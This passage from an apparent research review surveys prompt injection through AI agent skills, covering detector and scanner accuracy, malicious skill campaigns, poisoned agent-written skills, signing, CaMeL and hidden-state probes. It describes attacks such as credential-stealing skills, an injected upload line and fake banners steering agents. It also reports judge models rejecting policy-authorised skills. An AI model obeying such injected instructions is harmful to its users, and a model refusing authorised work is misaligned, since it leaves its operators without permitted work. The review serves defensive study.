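The last four detectors gave practically the same verdict on every document, so their verdicts didn't help identify which ones contained an attack. The DeBERTa-based detector, which is also from ProtectAI and is probably the one that Biswas tested, never flagged a document. A detector could behave this way if it received only the opening of each document, or if it received the whole document but the large amount of harmless text outweighed the attack in its verdict.

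Liu and colleagues conclude that the detectors either raise too many false alarms or miss too many attacks. This is slightly too negative about PIShield, which flagged none of the harmless documents and caught most of the attacks in five of the eight sets. It would be a useful first check but would not be enough on its own.

Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly all of the fake messages here, but it missed most of the mild instructions in Biswas's tests. The forceful wording of the fake messages may explain this difference. Wording can't explain why the detector also flagged 41% to 100% of documents without any attack, when its two versions flagged only 14.5% and 2.7% of harmless documents in Biswas's tests. The much greater length of the documents here is an obvious possible explanation, but the researchers may also have run the detector with different settings.

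Liu and colleagues also varied the amount of harmless text in the paper-reviewing task, keeping everything else the same. They tested PromptLocate, which finds and removes the injected passage after DataSentinel raises an alarm. Despite this defence, 13% of attacks succeeded with only the paper's abstract, 19% with two more sections, and 45% with the full paper. For MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore injections, the rates were 0%, 2% and 78%.

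The figures for the full paper appear to be wrong. For all seven conditions in that comparison, they equal the average over all four tasks in the main results. The results for paper reviewing alone are 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign 8B, so the real effect of length may be larger than reported. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't distinguish dilution from position.

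The position of injected text in these documents also affected how often the model followed it. In the code-reviewing task, Llama-3.1-8B followed injected text in 53% of cases when it was on the first line, 85% in the middle and 87% on the last line. If injection detectors, like many of the guards in *LongGuard*, are worse at catching text in the middle, injections there would be both likely to work and hard to detect. Neither study measured how often models followed injections and how often detectors caught them on the same texts.

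### The cost of splitting the input

An operator can split a long text into segments, check each one and flag the whole text if the detector flags any segment. Every passage then fits in the detector's window, is fairly close to the edge of a segment and has less harmless text around it.

But each segment adds another chance of a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 1% per segment, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 independent segments is about 39.5% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To keep the false positive rate for the whole text at 1%, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.02% of segments. The presentation skill would need about 124 segments of 512 tokens, so a detector with a 1% rate per segment would have about a 71% chance of flagging a clean copy.

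In practice, errors aren't independent, because a harmless document's subject or style may trigger several false alarms. If the same 1% of documents caused all the false alarms, the false-alarm rate for whole documents would stay at 1% however many segments each was split into.

Chen and colleagues measured the actual increase in the false positive rate for six guards. The rate was 14.2% for unsplit inputs of 256 words. The table shows the rates for inputs of 32,768 words.

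| Segment length | Number of segments | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 512 words | 64 | 34.9% |
| 256 words | 128 | 45.4% |
| 128 words | 256 | 57.7% |
| 64 words | 512 | 75.5% |

If every segment had an independent 14.2% chance of a false alarm, 64 segments would produce at least one almost every time. The measured rate was much lower, at 34.9%, partly because the researchers had removed any Wikipedia filler text that any of several guards flagged, so most segments were unlikely to cause an alarm. Real skills and emails are not filtered this way, so false alarms could well increase more steeply in practice.

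Even so, splitting helped these guards. Chen and colleagues chose the segment length based on the input's length, and kept the guard's first verdict if it was already "unsafe". The average F1 on their own benchmark rose from 64.9 to 82.0, and from 40.2 to 79.4 for the longest inputs, but the overall false positive rate also rose, from 16.9% to 29.4%. Among 1,000 skills of which 10 were malicious, that increase would mean about 291 false alarms instead of 168. The guards also had to process almost three times as many tokens for the longest inputs.

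Their other remedy leaves the text whole and sharpens the attention heads that respond most to harmful passages. A head uses a function called softmax to turn its raw scores into shares of attention. Dividing the scores by a number *τ* below 1 beforehand widens the differences between the shares. For example, if one word would get twice as much attention as another, it gets four times as much when *τ* is 0.5. This raised the average F1 to 76.4, with a false positive rate of 21.9%, and took less than twice the usual processing. Only operators who can change the guard's internal calculations can use this method, which rules out guards that a vendor offers only as an online service.

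Splitting the text barely helped PolyGuard and the strict version of Qwen3Guard, with average changes of −0.1 and 1.8 points over five test sets. Both were already among the better guards on long texts, so it may be better to choose a guard that handles length well than to split the text for a weak one.

The evidence on splitting text is less encouraging for injection detectors. Liu and colleagues found that shorter segments generally reduced missed attacks but substantially increased false alarms. None of the nine detectors they tested balanced the two well at any segment length.

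Splitting can also remove information that a detector needs. For example, the description of a skill's purpose may be thousands of words away from an upload instruction, so the two can end up in different segments. An operator could attach the description to every segment. RouteGuard avoids the problem because its model reads the whole of SKILL.md. Neither approach resolves a case like the backup line, which may be easier to judge when the agent tries to send the file to an unfamiliar server.

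## What can be caught before a skill is installed?

Researchers who examined 98,380 public skills in January 2026 confirmed 157 of them as malicious. One scanner on a large marketplace advises against installing nearly half of the skills there. The researchers certainly missed some attacks, but the figures probably differ mainly because scanners flag skills that could do harm, whether or not anyone built them to.

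### How many skills are malicious?

Published figures on dangerous skills differ widely because they count different things. Some count skills with a weakness, meaning a mistake an attacker could exploit, such as a command that exposes a password. Others count every skill that a scanner flags. A skill is malicious if its author meant to harm the user, but a suspicious pattern alone can't prove that intent, since a password manager, for example, has to read passwords.

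Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected the 98,380 skills from two community sites, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 patterns, such as collecting passwords or running code from the internet, and GPT-5.2 also read the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates. They ran each one three to five times in an isolated container that held fake passwords as bait, with a limit of 60 seconds. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an address that their documentation didn't mention. Two researchers reviewed the 762 by hand and confirmed that 157 were malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, including credential managers and programs for testing a company's defences.

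The figure of 157 may be too high or too low. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* re-examined the 157 skills and upheld only 95. It classed 34 as harmless and the other 28 as risky or of uncertain intent. The sites had removed 147 of the 157 within 30 days of a report, which Liu and colleagues take as independent support for their own verdicts. But a careful operator would also remove a skill that was merely suspicious.

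Liu and colleagues also checked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed. About eight (1.9%) were attacks that needed more than one session to work, which suggests roughly 80 in the whole group. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers that the test hadn't activated. If all the skills with such triggers in the whole group were malicious, about 4,000 of the 98,380 skills (4%) would be malicious. That is very unlikely, since harmless skills also contain many conditional instructions, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the triggers led to something harmful. No one ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

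The security firm Snyk audited 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub, the marketplace for the personal-assistant agent OpenClaw. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues report that 534 had at least one critical issue as of 3 February 2026, and manual review confirmed that 76 were malicious. All 76 had set off Snyk's detectors for malicious code and for suspicious downloads. However, the team found the 76 by reviewing skills that its scanners had flagged, so this result doesn't show that the detectors catch every attack.

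| What was counted | Collection | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one weakness | 42,447 skills, in an audit that Li and colleagues cite | 26.1% |
| At least one critical issue | 3,984 skills, Snyk | 13.4% |
| Flagged by pattern search | 98,380 skills, Liu and colleagues | 4.4% |
| Confirmed malicious | 3,984 skills, Snyk | 1.9% |
| Confirmed malicious | 98,380 skills, Liu and colleagues | 0.16% |
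| Still malicious after the second review | The same 98,380 skills | 0.10% |

These collections contain many near-copies. One party made 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, each imitating a different brand. Only 193 of the 703 real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* remain after exact duplicates are removed, so the earlier finding that 86.3% of the 703 rely on a fake prerequisite may largely describe a few prolific attackers. A scanner that recognises one template can also score well on such a collection without being good at finding new attacks.

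### Campaigns during 2026

The best-known campaign, ClawHavoc, hit ClawHub at the start of the year. According to Li and colleagues, Koi Security disclosed it on 1 February. By 5 February another security firm, Antiy, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers chose names close to those of popular skills and inflated download counts and ratings. Their skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

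Antiy's count is hard to reconcile with Snyk's. Antiy called 1,184 skills malicious, while Snyk found critical issues in fewer than half that many, even though it describes the 3,984 skills it scanned as everything ClawHub had ever hosted up to 3 February. Antiy may have counted versions or copies that Snyk counted once, Snyk's copy of the marketplace may have been incomplete, or its scanners may have missed most of the campaign. Antiy's figure is therefore better evidence of how easily attackers could publish skills than of how many different attacks there were.

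In July a malicious skill on skills.sh, another large catalogue, collected credentials from developers' computers and from the servers that build their software. Li and colleagues, citing the security firm Zenity, report more than 1.7 million installations before the campaign was disrupted in early August. They also say the campaign inflated download counts, so the number of victims could be much smaller. By June, skills.sh was already showing users the results of three commercial scanners, but this didn't prevent the campaign. Li and colleagues don't report the scanners' results for this skill.

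### How scanners examine a skill

The simplest scanners compare a skill's files with a list of known malware or suspicious patterns. This takes little computation and works well against copies of known attacks, but poorly against harmful instructions in new wording. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a comparison on 100 labelled skills, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal flagged none of the 19 skills with a prompt injection. Rules can also flag harmless text. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* describes a keyword rule that flags unrelated uses of the word "ignore" as injections.

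Data-flow analysis follows a piece of information through a program. If a script reads a password on one line and sends it over the network 50 lines later, the analysis can connect the two steps. This combination is a useful warning sign, since 58 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed both collected credentials and sent data out. But legitimate skills for online services also send out their own access keys, and the analysis can't distinguish a legitimate service from an attacker's server. It also works only on code in languages it supports. Cisco's scanner, for example, follows data through Python and shell scripts, so it can't analyze an instruction in plain English this way.

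A language model can read the instructions and the code together and compare both with the skill's description. Scanners differ in whether the model can remove findings. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* tested a version of Cisco's scanner in which the model can add findings or raise their severity but can't remove any that the rules produced, so the rules' false alarms remain. NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard both later use a model to discard findings it classifies as unfounded. This can remove false alarms, but it can also remove correct findings, as happened when AI-Infra-Guard discarded its own injection warning.

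Reading every skill in full with a strong model takes many tokens. Etteib and colleagues therefore used attention in a very small model to choose which passages the strong model should judge. This found about as many malicious skills as judging the full text, and the strong model read 2.8 times fewer tokens per skill. Human reviewers confirmed 131 of 359 flagged skills (36%) as malicious, so the 83% precision that the researchers report must refer to a narrower set of flags.

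A sandbox test runs the skill in an isolated environment and records which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. It can reveal behaviour that no file in the skill shows. Li and colleagues report that in December 2025, researchers at the security firm Cato Networks built a skill for making GIF images whose script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning a normal result to the agent. A sandbox with network access could have recorded the download. But a sandbox records only what happens during the test, so it would catch the backup line in the presentation skill if the tester asked for a change to a slide, but not if they asked for a summary. None of the six scanners in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* runs the skill.

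In June 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *The sorry state of skill distribution* that its researchers had bypassed several public scanners, mostly with less than an hour's work per attack. Benchmarks with a fixed set of attacks therefore probably overstate how many attacks a scanner would catch once attackers test their malicious skills against it. Some protections work without recognising an attack. ClawHub, for instance, distributes only approved file types and no compiled programs or archives, which rules out some hiding places with little inconvenience to honest authors.

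### Seven models as judges

In SKILL-INJECT, Schmotz and colleagues tested the simplest form of screening. They gave a model the text of a skill and its scripts and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether it would recommend the skill, followed by an explanation. The models judged clean skills, the same skills with an injection, and injected skills with a company policy that authorised the injected action. The table shows the percentage of skills each model recommended in each condition, where a perfect judge would score 100, 0 and 100.

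| Model | Clean | Injected | Injected, but authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 98.5 | 35.3 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 10.3 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.1 | 17.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 97.1 | 16.2 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 95.6 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 91.2 | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 97.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

The models recommended 88% to 99% of the clean skills and rejected most of the injected ones. These are good results for one short question, but the test was small. Every percentage in the table is consistent with a set of 68 cases. If that was the size, Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected two clean skills and accepted three injected ones. The benchmark also draws on only 23 skills, including Anthropic's own, which are probably tidier than the average marketplace skill.

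Some models were much better at spotting injections when judging skills than at resisting them when using skills. Sonnet 4.5 recommended only about one injected skill in ten, but as an agent it carried out 46.3% of the obvious injections. The comparison is rough because the two tests cover different sets of injections, but it suggests that a separate check before installation, when the model only has to judge the skill and isn't also working on the user's task, can help even if the same model does both jobs.

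That caution can also block legitimate skills, as the last column shows. If a company had used Opus 4.5 to screen skills, it would have had to overrule the model to install its own backup skill, even with a policy authorising it. The policy had as little effect on Sonnet 4.5 as on Opus 4.5, and almost as little on GPT-5.2-Codex. It had the most effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising its recommendation rate from 10.3% to 63.2%.

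### Why other scanners flag so many skills

The scanners in the POISE study flagged 74.6% of clean skills, whereas the SKILL-INJECT judges rejected at most 12%. Nobody has run both sets of detectors on the same skills, so the exact reason for the difference is unknown. Other studies show that the threshold, the question, the model and the choice of skills can each greatly change the result.

The effect of the threshold is easiest to see on ClawHub, which publishes its scan reports. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* collected about 84,000 reports from each of two scanners.

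| Share of ClawHub skills with | SkillSpector | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Any finding rated low or above | 91.4% | 55.2% |
| A finding rated high or above | 50.4% | 28.0% |
| Advice not to install | 45.8% | – |

SkillSpector flags between 46% and 91% of the same skills, depending on what counts as a flag. It adds up points for all its findings and multiplies the total if the skill contains scripts, so a long skill with many minor issues can reach the limit without any sign of an attack. The SKILL-INJECT judges gave one verdict on each skill as a whole and could disregard minor issues. This difference could well explain much of the gap.

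Many scanner alerts don't indicate an attack. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a study of the marketplace's scan results, explains that a SkillSpector issue often reflects the damage a skill could do if something went wrong, rather than abuse. *After the Party* (2026), which covers the growth and security of the same marketplace, reports that ClawHub's language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills as suspicious and one as malicious. Users who read "suspicious" as "probably an attack" will avoid thousands of harmless skills, but those who learn to ignore the label may install a harmful skill that the scanner correctly flagged.

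Detection also depends on what the model is asked. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) studies instructions that loosen or tighten human oversight, for example by telling an agent to skip a confirmation. The Cisco and NVIDIA scanners reached an F1 of at most 0.36 at finding instructions that loosen oversight. The model that the scanners use for their analysis reached 0.65 when the researchers asked it specifically about oversight instead of whether the skill was malicious. The scanners scored lower partly because they are designed to find malicious skills, and an instruction to skip a confirmation isn't necessarily malicious.

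Changing the model can have an even larger effect. On the real malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' collection, AI-Infra-Guard scored an F1 of 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6. Prompts also matter. When the researchers revised those of another scanner, skill-vetter, to address the mistakes they had found, its average F1 rose in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 points. It is therefore hard to judge a scanner's accuracy unless the operator states its model, prompt and threshold.

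The choice of skills matters because legitimate skills can do things that look suspicious. Trail of Bits points to a script in Anthropic's own skills for Office files, which makes a program load extra compiled code to work around a restriction in some sandboxes. A pattern rule in Cisco's scanner rated this a medium risk, while the scanner's language model rated it low based on the explanation in the skill. Both ratings are understandable, but a scanner that always accepted such explanations would be easy to fool.

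Scanners often disagree about the same skill. In *After the Party*, three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 ClawHub listings (38%). VirusTotal's results also shifted over time. In March 2026, *Context Matters* reported that VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of ClawHub skills, but the counts in *After the Party*, published in September, imply at most about 8%. On a reference set of 276 cases, about half of VirusTotal's flags were correct, and it caught about a quarter of the skills it should have flagged, so neither flag rate can be read directly as the share of dangerous skills.

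### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if few skills are malicious. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious, and its scanner has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The scanner catches 90 malicious skills and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495. Of the 585 flagged skills, only 15% are malicious. In general, if *π* is the share of malicious skills, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

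precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

If 0.16% of skills are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed, the same scanner would have a precision of about 3%. The next table applies measured error rates to the marketplace with 100 malicious skills. The rates for skill-vetter and Cisco's scanner come from *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. It ranks skill-vetter as the best detector overall and Cisco's scanner as the best that a marketplace uses. Both ran on Qwen3.6.

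| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| skill-vetter | 93.0% | 6.3% | 93 | 624 | 13% |
| Cisco's scanner | 95.1% | 17.8% | 95 | 1,762 | 5% |
| Opus 4.5 as judge | 95.6% | 2.9% | 96 | 287 | 25% |

The figures are probably optimistic, because researchers wrote many of the malicious skills in these tests and real attackers can adapt. The figure for Opus 4.5 also appears to rest on two false alarms. *SkillVetBench* reports that a language-model judge made no mistakes on 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills, but acknowledges that 100 skills can't prove the judge is perfect. A judge that wrongly flags 13% of harmless skills would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 22, and would produce almost 1,300 false alarms in this marketplace.

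A scanner can still be useful with a precision of 15%. In the invented example, it reduces the number of skills that need a closer look from 10,000 to 585. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 146 hours, compared with 2,500 for the whole marketplace. A clean result is informative too, since only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged skills are malicious, or about 0.1%, compared with 1% of the whole marketplace. Blocking all 585 without review would not be sensible, because 495 of them are harmless.

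Blocking only skills that two scanners both flag would reduce false alarms. If two scanners with these error rates erred independently, they would both flag about 81 malicious skills and 25 harmless ones. In practice, the same security tools and password managers would probably trigger both scanners, so more than 25 false alarms would remain. The marketplace would also miss more attacks than with either scanner alone.

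### Skills that agents write themselves

Some agents turn records of their past work into new skills, which never pass through a marketplace. An attacker who can insert a false record into the agent's history may influence what it learns. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillJack* with 65 poisoned task records that presented harmful actions, such as sending out data, as ordinary work. A language-model judge flagged 98.5% of the records. After a system called SkillX distilled the records into 264 skills, the same judge flagged only 11.4% of the skills.

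The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because each record produced about four skills on average, and some of those may have contained nothing harmful. But the judge flagged only 30 of the 264 skills (11.4%). Even if each came from a different record, they would cover only 46% of the records, so the detection rate did fall. Distillation had removed much of the detail that revealed the attack.

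Detection fell less with a second system, Anything2Skill, from 100% of records to 44.4% of the resulting skills. The system produced skills from only 27 of the 65 disguised records and from none of the 65 that described the same kinds of action in openly malicious terms. Distillation can therefore filter out crude attacks while making disguised ones harder to recognise. Ying and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, for distillation and judging, and a stronger judge might do better on the finished skills.

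Most of the evidence has gone by the time a skill is finished, so a company should scan the records before the agent learns from them, as well as the finished skills. Deleting a bad record after the agent has learned from it may not help. In a matched test, 80.0% of the attacks persisted after the researchers deleted the original records. They counted an attack as persisting if the agent still selected a skill that their detectors classed as harmful, but they didn't check whether any harm followed.

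### Signing, version pinning and provenance

A marketplace can also establish facts about a skill without judging its content. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved these exact files. A content hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the files, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Version pinning keeps an agent on one version, ideally identified by its hash. Provenance is the record of where a skill came from and who has changed it.

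| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Which key approved the files | Whether the key's owner is honest, or still controls the key |
| Verified publisher | Who is behind the account | Whether that person's skills are safe |
| Pinned version | That the files are the ones somebody chose | Whether they were safe then, and what they fetch later |
| Provenance record | The skill's source and history | Whether each change was harmless |

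Verifying publishers would have made ClawHavoc harder, because the attackers relied on lookalike names and throwaway accounts. But Li and colleagues stress that a signature proves who wrote a skill but not what they intended, so a signed skill can still steal passwords. ClawHub doesn't yet use signing throughout. *ClawHub Security Signals* describes a process in which the marketplace scans a skill, evaluates it and writes a summary card, with signing as a proposed final step.

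Pinning addresses a different attack, in which the author changes a harmless skill after users have installed it. With a pinned version, the change doesn't reach users until they accept it. This also delays legitimate fixes, and users who have to approve every update may stop reading them. Li and colleagues suggest asking for approval again only if a change exceeds some threshold. That threshold couldn't just be an amount of new text, since the backup line is a single sentence. The program would have to judge what the change does, which scanners already struggle to do.

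Neither a signature nor a hash covers material outside the skill's folder. AIR's skill would have kept the same hash throughout the attack in June, because only the web page changed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill that downloads a new copy of its instructions every time it runs, so its operator can at any time change what every user's agent does. They found unverifiable outside dependencies like this in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and in 21% of the confirmed malicious ones.

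Software packages pose the same problem but have a better solution. According to Li and colleagues, the security firm SafeDep showed in January 2026 that a script that names a package without fixing its version can install a malicious version that the attacker publishes months later. No review could find that version when the skill was installed, because it didn't exist yet. A lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package, prevents this with almost no work for the skill's author. For web pages, the author could put a copy of the relevant instructions in the skill's folder, where a scanner can read it and a hash covers it, though the copy will eventually go out of date.

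Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove the copies people have already installed. In the July campaign, the hosting platforms took down the listings and repositories within twelve hours of hearing about them, but copies remained on users' machines and on other sites. The skill format has no way to tell an agent that a skill has been withdrawn. A company can manage this itself if it limits its agents to an internal collection of skills, as Trail of Bits recommends, and controls who may add or update them. The company's reviewers would still need to check every outside link, since the maintainers of a community repository reviewed AIR's skill and still accepted it.

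## What can stop an attack while the agent is running?

If the agent's computer can't connect to the attacker's server, the backup line in the presentation skill fails, even if nobody has recognised it as an attack. Most other defences that work during a run depend on knowing who wrote each piece of text, which steps the user's request calls for, how the model's internal state changes during an attack, or which actions a skill needs. Some of these are much harder to establish for skills than for emails or web pages.

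### Ranking the sources of instructions

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt has more authority than the user, and the user has more than outside text such as tool results. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes this hierarchy as one of the core mechanisms for keeping models under control, and cites the chain of command in GPT-5's system card. Under an ideal hierarchy, an instruction in a retrieved document could never override the system prompt.

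Models treat instructions differently depending on their source. In the placement experiments, GPT-5.4 followed injections in the user's request far more often than those in files. Ranking sources also adds no extra step to the agent's work, so in principle the agent should complete nearly as many tasks.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports that recent evaluations found the hierarchy brittle in practice, because a model can give too much weight to a lower-ranked request. *IH-Challenge* (2026) presents a dataset for training frontier models to rank instructions better, so researchers evidently don't consider the problem solved.

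Skills add a difficulty that better training may not remove, because it is unclear how much priority a model should give a skill's instructions. If the model treats them like text from a web page, it should ignore the legitimate ones too. If it treats them like the system prompt, the backup line takes priority over the user's instructions. Even a clear priority order may not be enough, since models often violated the prohibitions that SKILL-INJECT placed in the system prompt.

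### Marking outside text as data

A developer can mark where outside text begins and ends for the model, without retraining it. Spotlighting does this by adding special delimiters or encoding the text. It works with any model and adds little to the prompt.

In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested spotlighting and five other simple defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They combined 16 tasks with nine harmful goals and four styles of injection, for 576 cases per model. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent used the tool the attacker wanted.

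| Defence | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 81.9 | 99.7 |
| Spotlighting | 98.8 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 99.7 | 86.3 | 99.7 |
| Repeating the user's task after outside text | 99.3 | 83.0 | 99.8 |
| Keyword filter | 98.4 | 86.5 | 99.8 |
| Rewording outside text | 99.8 | 86.8 | 99.7 |
| Language model as judge | 100.0 | 83.9 | 99.1 |

No defence lowered the rate by even one percentage point, and spotlighting raised it by nearly seven points for Qwen3-14B. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some defences distract the model. The other two models followed almost every injection even without a defence, so a defence could raise the rate much only for Qwen3-14B. All three are small open models, and a flagship model might make better use of the marks that spotlighting adds.

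Marking can't distinguish the backup line from the rest of the skill because, as Schmotz and colleagues argued, a skill consists of instructions. Marking could still help with the material a skill works on, such as the text of a presentation, because the agent shouldn't follow instructions found there.

A developer could also have a second model clean the skill. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* describes a "guardian" model that intercepts each skill as the agent loads it and passes on a rewritten version. A variant rewrites skills before the session, which avoids the delay of doing so while the agent is running. A guardian can work without a boundary between instructions and data, but it has to judge which instructions are harmful, so it faces the same hard cases as the scanners.

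### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, limits what injected text can do even if the text misleads a model. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, the design splits work between two models and uses labels called capabilities to control where data may go.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. A planning model, which receives only the request and descriptions of the tools, writes a short Python program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result. An interpreter runs the program and stores the notes as a variable that the planning model never receives. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the data came from and whether a policy allows the call.

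If the notes contain an instruction to delete the user's files, it may influence the quarantined model, but the program has no step for deleting files, so the injection can at most distort the summary. Outside text can't add actions to the plan, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the design on five models, with 949 attack cases per model. They adapted AgentDojo so that a central agent delegates work to specialised agents, each protected by CaMeL. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the model may not be immune to attacks stronger than those in the benchmark.

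All the remaining attacks crossed from one agent to another. In one case, a user asked for feedback on two people's websites, and one site contained an injection. The central agent pasted the feedback into its instruction to the agent that handles Slack messages. The Slack agent's planner treated the pasted text as part of its user's request and added the attacker's action to its plan. When the researchers made agents pass outside data separately from instructions, no attacks succeeded.

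#### The cost in completed tasks

On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL's protection lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Passing data separately between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

Most failures occurred because the planner had to write the program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when it gets an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps its planner anticipated. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch.

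The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write alternatives for everything that might appear, such as a cookie banner. The resulting plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

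Attackers can also exploit those extra alternatives. Foerster and colleagues designed attacks against their own defence, in which a fake cookie banner led the agent down a branch already in the plan and on to a malicious website. The attack made the agent choose a planned action at the wrong moment, without adding any action to the plan.

CaMeL's data policies address part of this gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of information flow in agents, reran CaMeL with policy checks on and off. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the paper describes the effect on users' tasks as a "collapse". With the checks off, one category of attack succeeded in 138 of 141 cases on the model MiMo-v2.5.

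Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without policies and found almost no successful attacks. The most likely explanation for the different results is that the tests used different kinds of attack. A fixed plan prevents new actions but doesn't protect the data that planned actions use.

#### When the procedure comes from a skill

CaMeL works out the permitted actions from the user's request, but a request to change a slide doesn't include the procedure for editing a presentation file, which is in the skill. Schmotz and colleagues conclude that such designs fail because skills add instructions while the agent is running.

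*The LLMbda Calculus* describes a similar case, an AgentDojo task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Without policy checks, the planner wrote a loop with an option for each tool, so the file's contents determined the agent's actions. The injection succeeded in both trials that used this loop. CaMeL's developers say it isn't meant to handle such cases, but an agent with skills does something similar every time it opens SKILL.md.

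Anyone combining CaMeL with skills would have to decide whether to let the planner read them. Keeping skills from the planner would leave it without the procedure the user installed. But if the planner reads them, the backup line can enter the program along with the steps for editing slides, and the interpreter will run it like any other step.

One compromise would be to let the planner read only reviewed skills and to quarantine everything those skills open or download. This would protect a benign presentation skill from an injection in the slides it opens. It would also have kept AIR's rewritten web page from adding steps to the plan, but benign skills that rely on online installation guides would stop working.

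A data policy that listed who may receive the presentation could block the upload even if the backup line entered the plan. But Foerster and colleagues note that such policies need tools with a clear purpose. A rule can govern a tool that sends email, but it can't easily govern a mouse click, because the effect of the click depends on what is on the screen. A general tool for running Python poses much the same problem, because one command may edit a slide and the next may upload it.

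### Checking the model's internal state

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether they could detect an attack in progress from a model's hidden states. They collected pairs of runs, one where an injection took over the agent and one where the agent behaved normally. For each of nine open models, they picked the layer that best distinguished the two and used it to train a probe, a small classifier that estimates the probability of an attack. A simpler method, without a classifier, calculated a "danger direction" from normal states to hijacked ones and measured how closely a new state pointed that way.

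They compared checking when a tool result enters the context window, before the model has chosen its next action, with checking later, when the model commits to a tool call. The table shows the percentage of attacks each method detected, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of normal cases.

| Model | Probe, at the tool call | Probe, at the tool result | Danger direction, at the tool call | Danger direction, at the tool result |
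|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.9 | 100.0 | 7.0 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.0 | 97.1 | 32.1 | 51.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 67.0 | 98.7 | 69.6 | 37.0 |

For Qwen3-14B, checking earlier raised the probe's detection rate from 53% to 97.12%. LLaMA's probe also improved, by almost 32 points. Zhu and colleagues name LLaMA as the exception to this pattern, but in the table that is true only of the danger direction.

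The researchers attribute the gain to checking before the injected text has fully influenced the model's internal state. It may also help that the attacker's words are the most recent text at that point. By the time the model writes a tool call, a fraudulent bank transfer may look much like an ordinary one. There is also little time to wait for more evidence, because in 98.6% of the successful attacks on Qwen3-14B, the harmful call was the agent's next action.

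However, the probes may detect the injection itself rather than the agent's decision to obey it. LLaMA3-8B obeyed the injection in all 576 cases, so its normal runs must have come from tests without one. A probe that only recognised injected text would have scored just as well on that model and had an advantage at the earlier moment. Such a probe might be much less accurate in a skill, where legitimate instructions surround the injection.

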